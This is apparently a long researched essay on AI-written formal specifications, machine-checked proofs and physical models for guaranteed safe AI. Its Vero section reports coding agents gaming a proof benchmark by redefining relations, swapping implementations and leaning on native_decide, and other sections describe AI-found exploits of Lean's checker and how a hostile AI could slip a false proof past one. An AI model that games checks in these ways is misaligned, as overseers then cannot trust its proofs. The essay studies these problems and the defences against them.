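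### Help that leaves the decision to people

AI can still save people time if it asks them the right questions. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop at Microsoft Research, writes several candidate programs, looks for inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user about those inputs. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers no has made clear, without reading any formal language, that the result shouldn't contain repeats.

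In a trial, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. This is the best evidence that people can quickly clarify what they want code to do, although the trial was small and its tasks were short. The developers' answers to TiCoder's questions amount to a set of tests, so a person or an AI still has to generalise them into a specification that covers every input.

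AI can also draft specifications from documents. Lahiri reports that a system called 3DGen turned published standards for 20 network formats into specifications in a specialised language, and another tool used these to produce verified code for reading the data. Standards are a good case for AI because committees have already argued about what each field means, while few companies describe their own software so carefully.

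AI is even better suited to looking for contradictions, since a solver or a proof can confirm what it finds. Wang and colleagues used Verus to look for preconditions that no input satisfies and postconditions that every output satisfies. Now that proofs take little effort, an AI could go further and try to prove that the sorting program's specification allows only one output for each input. The proof would fail if the specification said only "the output is in order", and the AI could show the user two outputs allowed for the same input, such as the empty list and 1, 2, 3. The user would then have to say whether this was intended, since some programs should be free to choose between several outputs.

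The seL4 team had to change its specification many times while working on the proof. If AI can attempt such a proof in hours, people may find problems in a specification before they have built much on it.

There is less evidence about explanations in plain words. Kleppmann imagines AI translating between formal and natural language, so that a person could read the translation instead of the formula. Dai and colleagues tested an automatic version of this. A model translated each specification into English and back, and they kept the specification if the result was equivalent to the original. On the competition problems, only 11% to 43% of the specifications they kept were correct, because a wrong specification also passes if it is translated faithfully. Users might have noticed the mistakes by reading the English, but the study didn't test this.

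Most trials with users haven't measured whether people can find mistakes in AI-written specifications. Faria and colleagues gave seven master's students six Dafny exercises each. The students completed 86% of the exercises with the AI tool and 42% without it, and the average time fell from 11 minutes to 6. The exercises came with tests that only a correct specification could pass, so the students didn't have to judge the AI's specifications. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 participants who didn't know which tool had produced each specification gave the AI system's output good ratings for clarity and for capturing what the code was meant to do. But experts also thought well of the specification that an empty list could satisfy. A better trial would plant mistakes in AI drafts and count how many of those mistakes people find, with and without an explanation.

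### Does the bottleneck move to the specification?

Kleppmann expects that once AI writes the proofs, the hard part will be defining the properties that people care about. He says that reading and writing specifications will still take expertise and careful thought, but he regards this as progress.

The available figures support him. If AI had done everything for seL4 except write the formal specifications, the specifications would have become the bottleneck, but the project would have taken six person-months instead of more than twenty person-years. Yang and colleagues needed several person-weeks to write specifications for the 164 Python problems. If that means four weeks of 40 hours, each specification took an expert about an hour.

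Others hope to avoid most of this work by letting AI infer specifications from existing code, and the results of Faria and colleagues are encouraging. But such a specification can describe what the code does, including its bugs. Suppose a programmer typed 105 instead of 95 in the controller for the water tank. An AI that looked only at the code would write that the valve shuts at 105 litres, and the proof would succeed even though the tank would overflow. The AI made a similar mistake in one of the four faulty specifications in Faria and colleagues' study. The comment asked for any position where a number occurs, but the code happened to return the first one, so the AI's specification required the first.

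A language model can avoid some of these mistakes because it also reads names, comments and documentation. An older tool, Daikon, infers properties by observing a program as it runs, so it can't tell a bug from intended behavior. Lahiri reports that specifications written by early language models caught one in eight of the bugs in a collection of real Java errors, including some that Daikon had missed. To catch such a bug, a model has to infer what the programmer meant.

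If an engineer is translating a program from C to Rust or making it faster, the new version should do what the old one did, so the old code is the best specification available. Some properties, such as "the program never crashes", make sense for almost any program, so nobody needs to infer them. This helped Claude with its proofs about open-source libraries.

AI can therefore write most of the text of many specifications, but people still have to make the decisions that the code and documents leave open. A short function may require one such decision or none, and a person can answer a question about it in seconds. This help is significant, and it came from models that were not superintelligent. It is also evidence against Dickson's claim that AI would do little for specification, at least for specifications of a program's own behaviour.

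There is little evidence about large systems, because almost all of these studies used functions of a few dozen lines. Lahiri points out that it isn't clear what a postcondition should look like for some kinds of software, such as code that responds to events as they arrive. Even for Signal's encryption library, AI didn't write the specifications alone.

### "Do no harm"

Dickson was more concerned with requirements about the world outside the program. A commenter under his essay, who strongly supports proof-carrying code, explains why these are much harder. A proof can show that a program never writes outside its own memory or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. With better tools, it could show that the program always behaves as its designers intended, which would also protect it against many attacks.

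But suppose the program must never harm other systems either, and an old MySQL database server somewhere on the internet has an undiscovered bug that a certain series of ordinary requests would trigger. The commenter asks how anyone could write a specification that forbids triggering it. A rule against affecting anything would work, but it would make the program useless. Any other rule would have to cover every way an outside system can fail, and people don't know them all. The commenter expects biology to be harder still, because a database server's code can at least be known completely.

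The commenter is right that no list of forbidden effects can be complete. A capable AI might find many of the missing effects and add them, but nobody could tell when the list was finished.

People can sometimes prove that the target resists attack instead. In the same discussion, Omohundro says he wants to protect infrastructure by proving that a specified class of attackers can't do specified things to it, such as obtain its cryptographic keys. For MySQL, this would mean proving that the server handles every possible request safely. What other programs send would then no longer matter, and the specification would cover only the server's own behaviour, which is the kind of specification AI can help to write. Omohundro concedes that older systems would remain vulnerable until someone replaced them. The approach also works only for things people can redesign, and nobody can redesign the human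 body to withstand every virus.

Another option is to list what the system is allowed to do, as Omohundro proposes for DNA machines, though people still have to decide what belongs on the list.

Some requirements are unclear simply because people disagree about them. Dickson's example is misinformation. A genuine photograph posted out of context can badly mislead people, and it isn't obvious whether a rule against misinformation should forbid posting it that way. AI could write a precise specification for either answer and show people which photographs each one would block, but they would still have to choose.

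## Can a machine-checked proof still mislead?

A machine-checked proof can mislead people if the checker has a bug, if the proof depends on an assumption nobody has checked, or if the theorem isn't the one they wanted. There were documented cases of all three in 2026. Automatic checks now catch most of the first two problems, but only a person can tell whether the theorem is the one they wanted.

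Lean's official guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, whose authors may exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It counts every unreviewed AI-written proof as malicious. This is sensible even if the AI has no bad intentions, because training can reward it for anything the checker accepts.

### A very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

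In September 2026, Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits in a screenshot. Lean 4.33.1 marked it as correct, although it is nonsense.

The trick uses a function that cuts a piece out of a string. Lean has a logical definition of this function, which proofs reason about, and a compiled version, which runs faster. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version gave back the whole text. The `native_decide` command lets a proof run compiled code and accept the result. A proof that used both versions could therefore show that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction prove any statement.

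The defect affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after Trail of Bits reported it. Five days later they corrected the remaining mismatch, and both fixes are in version 4.34.0.

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is not affected. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, which are the statements its proof assumes without proving them. Using `native_decide` adds an axiom, because the proof then assumes that the compiled code is right. The fake proof had this extra axiom. Anthropic's final build fails unless the theorem depends on exactly Lean's three standard axioms, which Mathlib also uses.

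### Bugs in the kernel

That defect was outside the kernel, the small program that checks every proof. But the kernel also had bugs that summer, and AI helped people find several of them.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean accepted it only because its kernel, the program that checks proofs, failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after another researcher reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. skybrian quotes their account of the incident in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

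A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, had also accepted the disproof. Nanoda did check the part that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug let the disproof through. A fix for that bug had come out only a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove a contradiction, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. Nanoda caught the exploits of one but accepted the bogus proof based on another, apparently because it had the same bug. The third corrupted the official checker's memory on machines with at least 18 gigabytes free, and didn't affect checkers that don't use Lean's runtime.

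A second checker helps a lot, but two checkers can share a mistake, especially if one copies the other's design. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker written in Lean that can check all of Mathlib and takes only 20% to 50% longer than the official one. But its code for the complicated definitions was ported from the official checker, so it had the Collatz bug too. Carneiro has also proved parts of the kernel correct, which could eventually rule out such bugs. Lean (2026) describes a public site where anyone can submit a checker, so that disagreements between checkers expose bugs.

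All three of Selsam's bugs require a deliberately constructed input, so a proof written in good faith is very unlikely to trigger them. Anthropic checked the Fermat proof with the official kernel and nanoda before the September fixes. In principle, the proof could depend on the bug that both checkers shared, though there is no sign that it does. Running corrected versions of both checkers would rule this out.

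### How agents make a task trivial

Ye and colleagues, who built the Vero benchmark of whole programs, found that agents often took shortcuts that the benchmark's rules forbid. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 at very high effort failed to prove, 14% had answers that the grader rejected as cheating.

"Cheating" is a harsh word for many of these cases. Across all four agents and both versions of the test, the grader rejected 368 proofs because of their axioms, or about 1.7% of the 21,640 results, usually because they used `native_decide`. In one library, for example, GPT-5.5 had to show that converting each of 58 digits to a character and back gives the same digit, and it used `native_decide` to run all 58 cases as compiled code. The claim is true and the command is a normal part of Lean, but the kernel never checked the calculation. GPT-5.5 failed 28 of that library's 53 specifications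 this way.

Changing a definition is worse. Suppose an agent has to prove that the water in the tank is always at or below 100 litres, and can redefine "at or below" so that every number is at or below every other. The proof is then easy, but the tank may still overflow. In Lean, an agent can add such a definition and give it priority over the standard one, so that it applies even in specifications the agent never edited. The new definition wouldn't show up in the list of axioms. Vero's grader checks for such definitions using fixed rules and, in doubtful cases, a language model.

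Ye and colleagues found a subtler trick while developing Vero. The program had to find the cost of the cheapest route through a network. The agent defined its function as the lowest cost, if there is one, without saying how to calculate it, which made the specifications about lowest costs true by definition. It then told Lean to run an ordinary route-finding program instead. That program matched the reference's answers on 20,440 test networks and may well have been correct, but the proof wasn't about that program. Stronger specifications wouldn't have helped, because the definition picks whatever answer they require. The grader now forbids the instruction that swaps one function for another.

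The simplest defence is to freeze everything the agent isn't supposed to write. Vero's grader puts the agent's answers into a fresh copy of the project, which undoes any changes to the specifications or the original definitions. For mathematics, Lean has a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator then builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, replays it through Lean's kernel and confirms that it proves the same theorem. Users can also run the proof through a second checker, nanoda.

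Freezing works especially well when the final statement uses few definitions. The Fermat agents wrote a huge number of definitions, but the theorem needs only whole numbers, addition, powers and a comparison, all of which were already in Lean or Mathlib. A bad definition in the middle of the proof could make a lemma useless but couldn't change what the final theorem means.

A machine-checked proof could still mislead someone who reuses the lemma. The project's documentation warns readers not to cite its special cases of famous theorems as formalisations of the general theorems.

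### Proving the wrong theorem

Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that language models sometimes prove an easier mathematical problem than the one they were given. Xu and colleagues found much the same with C programs. Comparator catches this only if a person has already written the formal statement.

Careful reviewers also miss misstatements. Ye and colleagues reviewed Vero's specifications by hand, but later found 38 defective ones in 9 of the 43 repositories. Eighteen came from mistranslated definitions or meanings, and 17 lacked a necessary condition. Three of these 17 were for a library that combines two rows of bits. They required the result to always be as long as the first row, but it is shorter if the second row is shorter. The researchers added a condition that both rows be the same length.

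Four other specifications in that library failed when a row had too many bits for the count to fit in a machine integer. The researchers' first correction was also wrong, and a second AI agent rejected it.

They found these defects with what they call an audit mechanism, which lets an agent prove that the task is faulty instead of completing it. Write $S(p)$ for "program $p$ meets specification $S$". The agent can then submit a proof that no program meets $S$:

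$$\neg \exists p\; S(p)$$

The agent can also prove that several specifications contradict each other, even though a program could meet each one separately. If the task includes finished code, the agent can prove that the code fails a specification.

One contradiction concerned Base64, a way of writing data as text in which "=" fills unused space at the end. One specification required the program to recognise "=" as filler, while another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the computer's character table, a range that includes "=". Both specifications had passed human review, but GPT-5.5 proved that no program could meet both.

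Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 defects and OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If the two had searched independently, we could estimate the total number of such defects as $33 \times 30 / 25$, or about 40, which would leave two undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because AI agents tend to overlook the same things.

The audit also can't detect specifications that require too little of a program, because its proofs only show that a specification requires too much. For example, it would pass a specification for a sorting program that says only "the output is in order", which a program could meet by always returning an empty list. Ye and colleagues therefore still had people review every specification for its meaning.

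### Do the checks stay cheap?

Machine checking scales to long proofs. Building and checking the Fermat proof takes about 563 core-hours. At an illustrative 5 cents per core-hour, that costs about $28, compared with roughly $300,000 for writing the proof at list prices. If the cost of checking grows in proportion to length, a proof a hundred times longer would cost about $2,800 to check. A second checker of similar speed might double the cost.

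Length isn't a perfect guide, because a short proof can make the kernel do an enormous calculation. Lean 4.34.0 limits this by not computing whole numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, unless the user raises the limit.

The strict rules also make some facts harder to prove. When people ban `native_decide`, the AI has to find another proof of facts that a computer could confirm by checking each case, and it may fail.

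Human review costs more than having an AI agent write the code and proofs. Preparing a Vero repository took several hours to a few days of hands-on work, much of it spent reviewing definitions and specifications. The best agent's attempt at the code and proofs cost about $67 per repository, far less than a few days of an expert's time, even at a modest wage.

How much people have to read depends on the statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is. That is very little for Fermat's Last Theorem and much more for Signal's encryption. AI can therefore make proofs much longer without giving people more to read, but more complicated systems still take more of their time.

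### Using an AI that nobody trusts

People already use proofs without trusting the AI that wrote them. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, for example, requires only that a solution be correct and pass comparator's tests. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted the same arrangement for powerful AI.

The bugs of 2026 show how much this depends on good checkers. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), one that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol could not get past comparator. But the Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the bug behind the Collatz disproof could, and its *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists another that could. An OpenAI agent also turned one of the September bugs into two different exploits, so AI well short of superintelligence can already attack a proof checker.

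Defenders can use the same AI to look for bugs first, and they have some advantages. The kernel is small, which limits how much code they have to search. An attacker also has to fool the current version of every checker the user runs. After each fix, people can run their old proofs through the corrected checker, which takes only some computing time.

Rechecking is good enough for mathematics and most software, because people can withdraw a false theorem or patch a program. It is much less useful when an AI's output takes effect as soon as its proof passes, as in the guaranteed safe AI proposals. If a hostile AI gets a false proof past a DNA machine's checker and the machine makes a virus, fixing the checker a week later won't contain it. For ordinary engineering, existing checks are strong enough to make AI-written proofs useful now. To rely on proofs from a capable and hostile AI, people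 would need several checkers that share little of their design, preferably including one fully proved correct.

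## Can AI build formal models of machines and physical processes?

AI can already write formal models of machines that behave as their manuals describe, such as computer processors. For a pump or a power grid, it can write the equations, but someone still has to measure the real equipment. There is little evidence so far of AI producing a model of such equipment with a proved limit on the model's errors. Without that limit, a proof about the model may not hold for the machine.

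### A valid proof and a wet floor

The proof about the water tank assumed that the valve shuts immediately. Suppose the real valve takes up to a minute to close. If the level is just under 95 litres at one check, the controller leaves the valve open, and the level can be just under 98 at the next. The controller then sends the "shut" signal, but up to 3 more litres can enter while the valve closes. The level can therefore approach 101 litres in a tank that holds 100.

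The tank overflowed even though the controller's code is correct and the owner has a valid, machine-checked proof that it can't.

Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal verification tool called PropCheck to check the lander's computer system for errors in every case the design allowed. The resulting guarantee didn't cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, so removing every software fault would reduce the failure rate to about 40%.

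A guarantee about software can still be valuable when attackers target the software. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security testers. One test system was a manned helicopter, and the proofs helped keep intruders out of its computers but didn't show that the helicopter would fly safely.

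Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. This could work for a computer chip, but an ordinary valve has no cryptographic key, so someone would have to inspect it in person.

### Bounds instead of predictions

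Ammann's main answer is that the model only has to be a sound over-approximation, which means it must allow everything the real machine can do. The tank model didn't meet this requirement because it left out the slow valve, although its limit on the inflow was correct.

We can repair it by putting a limit on the closing time too. The engineer doesn't need to know how long the valve will take on a particular day, only a time that it never exceeds. Let $T$ be the shut-off level in litres, $q$ the greatest inflow in litres a minute, and $d$ the longest closing time in minutes. A level below $T$ at one check is below $T + q$ at the next, and at most $qd$ more litres enter while the valve closes. The level therefore always stays below

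$$T + q(1 + d)$$

With $T = 95$, $q = 3$ and $d = 1$, this limit is 101. If the engineer lowers the shut-off to 94, the limit is 100 and the tank is safe again. An engineer who knew only that the valve closes within three minutes would have to lower the shut-off to 88. Uncertainty reduces the tank's usable capacity, but the proof still applies to the real tank as long as $q$ and $d$ are true limits.

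Only some uncertainties come with probabilities. The manufacturer may know that one gauge in a million fails each day, while the inflow could be anything from 0 to 3 litres a minute, with no way to tell which values are more likely. Ammann wants models that can handle both, so that a proof could give an upper limit on the probability of an overflow without assuming anything about the pattern of the inflow.

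A model can also leave out detail that doesn't affect the result. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The hardest part to simulate was the soft rubber of the bat hitting the ball, but a simplified version with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that there is no certified limit on how far the springs can differ from the rubber. That hardly matters in table tennis, where an error loses the robot a point, but a safety proof would need such a limit.

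### A monitor and a spare valve

Even a cautious limit can prove false, for example if limescale gradually slows the valve. This is why the guaranteed safe AI framework includes a monitor and a backup controller. If the valve used to close in 20 seconds and now takes 50, the monitor can warn the owner before closing takes more than a minute. If the valve breaks suddenly, the monitor can't give this early warning, so the backup must be able to prevent an overflow in the time left.

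The same arrangement can make an untrusted AI safe to use. Suppose an AI controls the inflow in some way that nobody understands, and the tank has a spare valve that the AI can't override. The spare valve closes within a minute, so it can prevent an overflow from any level up to 97 litres. At each check, a simple program closes the spare valve if the level is above 94 litres, and otherwise leaves the AI in charge for another minute. The level can be at most 97 litres at the next check, so the spare valve can still close in time. This proves the tank safe without any assumption about the AI's intelligence or intentions.

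Ammann describes a general version called the black-box simplex architecture. The verifier only has to show that the advanced controller keeps the system in a state from which the backup can recover it, so the proof covers a short time ahead. Short-term guarantees are therefore more useful than Dickson suggests, but only if a safe fallback exists. We can always shut off the water to a tank, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and switching off an entire power grid would cause the blackout that the system was meant to prevent.

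In a comment under Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless" if people believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed". The proof guarantees safety only if the model is sound, and the monitor is there in case it isn't. The backup valve must also work, so it needs its own model and tests.

### How bounds become useless

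A model that allowed every possible inflow would be sound, but we couldn't prove anything useful with it. Bounds can become this loose even when the initial measurements are good.

Omohundro gives a very simple example. Interval arithmetic replaces each unknown number with a range and calculates a range for the result. To subtract one range from another, it takes the lowest possible value minus the highest, and then the highest minus the lowest. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, it calculates

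$$x - x \in [0 - 1,\; 1 - 0] = [-1, 1]$$

The answer is always 0, but the method treats the two copies of $x$ as if they could differ.

The same thing can happen with machines. Suppose two tanks each start with 50 litres, and a pump moves up to 3 litres a minute from the first to the second. After ten minutes, the first holds between 20 and 50 litres and the second between 50 and 80. Adding these ranges gives a total between 70 and 130 litres, although the total is always 100.

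One remedy is to split the ranges. If we divide $[0, 1]$ into ten equal pieces and calculate $x - x$ on each, the result is between −0.1 and 0.1. But dividing the ranges of six variables into ten pieces each gives a million combinations. A much better remedy is to notice that the water leaving one tank enters the other, so the total never changes. Omohundro expects advanced AI provers to find such relationships and calculate accurate bounds. This is plausible because "the total is 100" is an invariant, and AI has become much better at finding invariants in programs.

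Ingenuity can't help if the machine itself magnifies small differences. Suppose a heating system multiplies a room's deviation from its target temperature by 0.8 every hour, while draughts add at most 0.1 degrees. If the deviation starts within 0.5 degrees, it stays within 0.5 degrees forever, because $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5$. If a quantity instead grew by 10% at every step, an initial uncertainty of 0.01 would grow to about 138 after 100 steps. Engineers use feedback to make machines behave like the heating system, so it can be easier to prove something about a machine than about the weather.

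For more complicated machines, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system is close to its target, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy until it hangs still. Like a proof, a Lyapunov function is much easier to check than to find. Ammann wants AI to train neural networks as certificates of this kind when people can't write one by hand. If that works, AI's skill at proofs will help with physical systems too, but only once somebody has a sound model of them.

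Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that useful sound bounds are feasible "risible", and has bet against one proposed demonstration, a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. That dismissal is too sweeping, because the tank and the heating system have useful bounds. But the worry is reasonable for large systems, whose models depend on many limits being true at once. If a model depends on 1,000 limits, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 37%.

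Attackers make physical models less reliable. Mechanical engineers rely on models of how steel beams bend, and Omohundro points out that someone could make those models false by tampering with the manufacture of the beams. Measurements of ordinary beams wouldn't reveal the tampering, so a proof against a capable attacker also has to cover the ways the attacker could change the materials.

### What has AI modelled so far?

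The best evidence that AI can model a machine is the formal model of the Arm processor used in the proof about Signal's encryption library. Google DeepMind's agents, which are far short of superintelligence, wrote most of the model. But chip designers decide exactly what each instruction should do and write it down, an advantage the agents wouldn't have when modelling a pump.

Even a computer can behave differently from how its manual describes. Most memory chips are vulnerable to an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program reads some rows of memory in a pattern that changes the data in neighbouring rows. A model in which memory always keeps what a program stored is wrong for these chips. Omohundro thinks a full solution would probably need a model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics.

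When there is no manual, an AI has to work out the rules from what it observes. In 2024, WorldCoder did this in simple computer worlds such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A language model wrote a Python program to predict the effect of each action, and revised it when a prediction was wrong. In 2025, PoE-World modeled the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge by combining many small programs, each describing one regularity. The same year, Google DeepMind had a language model write simulators for ten games from their rules and examples of play. A search program that used these simulators matched or outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten.

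None of these systems came with a proved error bound for a physical machine. They also modeled computer games, so an exact program for each one already existed and the AI only had to write an equivalent one, but no such program exists for a pump.

Testing can provide a limited bound on how often a simulator fails. If it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$, which is 0.3% after 1,000 tests. This assumes that the tests resemble the situations in which people will use the simulator. We wouldn't learn much about an old valve full of limescale from a thousand tests of a new valve with clean water.

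AI can't easily shorten these tests. To be 95% confident that fewer than one closure in 1,000 takes longer than a minute, an engineer would have to see about 3,000 closures in a row without a slow one. At two minutes per closure, this takes 100 hours. An AI could design the test and write the model in minutes, but the owner would still have to wait about four days or buy more valves to test at once. Four days is a modest delay, but testing equipment that fails only after years of use would take far longer.

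People have also been writing established science in Lean, which should make models easier to build. One group of chemists formalised Langmuir's theory of how gas molecules stick to a surface. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of the surface that is covered and $p$ the gas pressure. Molecules land on the empty part at a rate $a p (1 - \theta)$ and leave the covered part at a rate $b\theta$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. When the two rates are equal,

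$$\theta = \frac{Kp}{1 + Kp}, \qquad K = \frac{a}{b}$$

The chemists have to state every condition in Lean, such as $b$ not being zero. An AI could now write this proof easily, and systems such as Ax-Prover have handled harder problems in quantum physics. But the theory assumes that all sites on the surface are alike and that the molecules don't affect each other. Lean can't check whether this is true of a particular piece of metal. Someone also has to measure $K$.

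A library of such theories would still save work. Omohundro wants one for every branch of engineering, so that designers can combine models that others have already checked. AI could write most of it, and could also warn an engineer who had left out the valve's closing time. It would have learned from many manuals that valves take time to close, even without data on how long this one takes.

### Does the Yang–Mills proof help?

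Dickson wrote in 2024 that AI had shown no sign that it would soon produce a complete set of rules for physics that a computer could run. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, whose equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces.

Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well. But those predictions rely on approximations, and nobody had proved that the full quantum theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. OpenAI's model proved this for the "pure" theory, which contains force-carrying particles but no matter.

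The announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* dates the written proof to 9 September and the completed Lean version to 16 October. According to Mint, the Lean version has about a million lines and the written proof has 1,147 pages, which the five physicists who assessed it do not claim to fully understand. They declared themselves satisfied with the Lean version on 10 November.

People still dispute how much of the official prize problem this solves. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that OpenAI proved only "weak existence", which the problem's authors explicitly exclude unless the solver also establishes further properties. Roughly, weak existence means that some selection of approximations to the theory, made on finer and finer grids, approaches a limit, but the proof may reveal little about that limit. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … shows why this can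 be unsatisfying, because one selection of its terms approaches 0 and another approaches 1. The objection is to what the theorem means, not to the validity of the proof.

Whoever is right about the prize, an engineer can't use a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists to model a machine, because the proof doesn't calculate how anything behaves. Similarly, we can prove that the equation $x^5 - x - 1 = 0$ has a solution without calculating it. The left side is −1 when $x = 1$ and 29 when $x = 2$, so it must equal 0 somewhere in between.

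The pure theory also contains no matter, so it can't describe a machine such as a pump. OpenAI's material does cover quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, but according to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, it doesn't establish how quarks bind together. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that the proof is a very important milestone but unlikely to change how physicists work.

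Even a complete fundamental theory of physics would leave most of the modelling to do. In the discussion under Dickson's essay, Omohundro argues that the known laws of physics already cover everything in everyday life, and that engineers have their own reliable models for materials and fluids. Another commenter replies that someone who knew only the fundamental theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure, because physicists use experiments to help choose their approximations. Both points suggest that an engineer modelling a valve should start with engineering models and measurements.

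OpenAI's work on fluids is closer to engineering but has a similar limitation. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, where the smooth flow they describe breaks down. Real water is made of molecules and doesn't become infinitely fast, so the proof concerns where the model stops matching the world. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* describes the problem as having no clear practical value. The tank proof doesn't need this result, because a limit on the inflow is enough.

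Like the Fermat proof, the Yang–Mills proof weakens Dickson's argument about experts. It builds on methods that the physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes ten people with Balaban's skill could have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, a shortage of skilled labour delayed the proof, and AI supplied that labour, though again none of it involved measurements.

### Britain's attempt, and why it changed

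ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to test whether AI could help people model real physical systems well enough to prove things about them. In *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need*, Dalrymple (2023) stated the belief behind the programme, which was that people would eventually be able to build auditable models of all the physical and social phenomena that human flourishing depends on, and so should start now.

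Dalrymple's original thesis for the programme, published in 2024, set out a more specific plan in which AI at or near human level, rather than superintelligence, would help experts write models of systems such as power grids. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI act only with a proof that it met a safety requirement. ARIA hoped to show by the end of the programme that, in at least one narrow field, an AI system with such guarantees could perform better and more reliably than existing methods.

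Work on applications began in 2025. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams across the UK received funding, two of them led by Oxford. One Oxford project, *ARIA SAGEflex*, is about balancing supply and demand at the edges of the electricity grid. Machine learning programs could coordinate this, but grid operators won't adopt them without safety guarantees. The project's first objective was to produce a set of test problems.

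Another team worked on supply chains for medicines. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models, and is now working with companies to build and test applications. Much of what a modeller needs to know is in people's heads. AI can turn an interview into equations, but somebody has to arrange the interview and confirm that the equations are right.

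ARIA then changed course twice. In November 2025, it decided to drop the £18 million machine-learning team. Dalrymple told ARIA that he would probably have selected none of the applicants anyway. In 2026, ARIA cancelled its planned second call for applications to physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. It has since funded eight security projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices.

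ARIA says it turned the programme towards making society harder to attack because AI had advanced faster than it projected, and because it had been wrong to think the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that countries had become less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper for powerful AI. The change was not a response to a failed attempt to model a power grid.

Dalrymple also gave a practical reason, which was that people get results faster in information technology. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for places such as power stations and waterworks, whose equipment now communicates over the internet. This would protect physical machines while avoiding the hardest part of modelling them, because proving that a firewall blocks unauthorised messages doesn't require a model of a turbine.

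ARIA is still working on physical models. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a £14.2 million call for tools, including AI assistants that help people write and review these models. The programme is also developing a common language in which people and AI can combine different sorts of model, such as equations for a motor, probabilities for the weather and a program for the controller. For climate, epidemics and the economy, though, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to change from proving a model correct to proving it consistent, which means showing that it doesn't contradict itself. A consistent model can still describe the world inaccurately.

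ARIA's decisions are therefore weak evidence about what AI can model, because ARIA cancelled the largest planned test before anyone ran it. They are better evidence about timing, because people with the money and desire to prove things about physical systems decided that software would give them useful results sooner. Ammann has left open whether to invite more applications in 2027, the year the programme ends.

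## Can living things and people be modelled well enough to prove anything about them?

Nobody can yet model a human body well enough to prove that a new virus won't harm it, or a mind well enough to prove that a conversation won't mislead it. Dickson's argument that help will come late is strongest here. AI has sped up parts of the biology, but much of the missing knowledge has to come from experiments. People could still make a DNA machine safer with narrower proofs, some of which don't require a model of the body.

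### What would a proof about a virus need?

A DNA sequence can do harm in many ways. It might be the genome of a new virus, or someone might insert it directly into a person's cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Dickson argues that even for viruses alone, predicting the effect precisely requires simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years.

He compares this with the most advanced cell simulation he could find. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of one cell, which contained about two billion atoms. They made the task easier by choosing a "minimal cell", a bacterium that biologists had stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them much more complicated.

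A simulation also needs initial conditions, which describe the system's state at the start. Even with a perfect set of laws for the body, a biologist would have to measure a patient's cells before predicting what a virus would do to them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that nobody can work out from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic to humans. Dickson replies that collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling.

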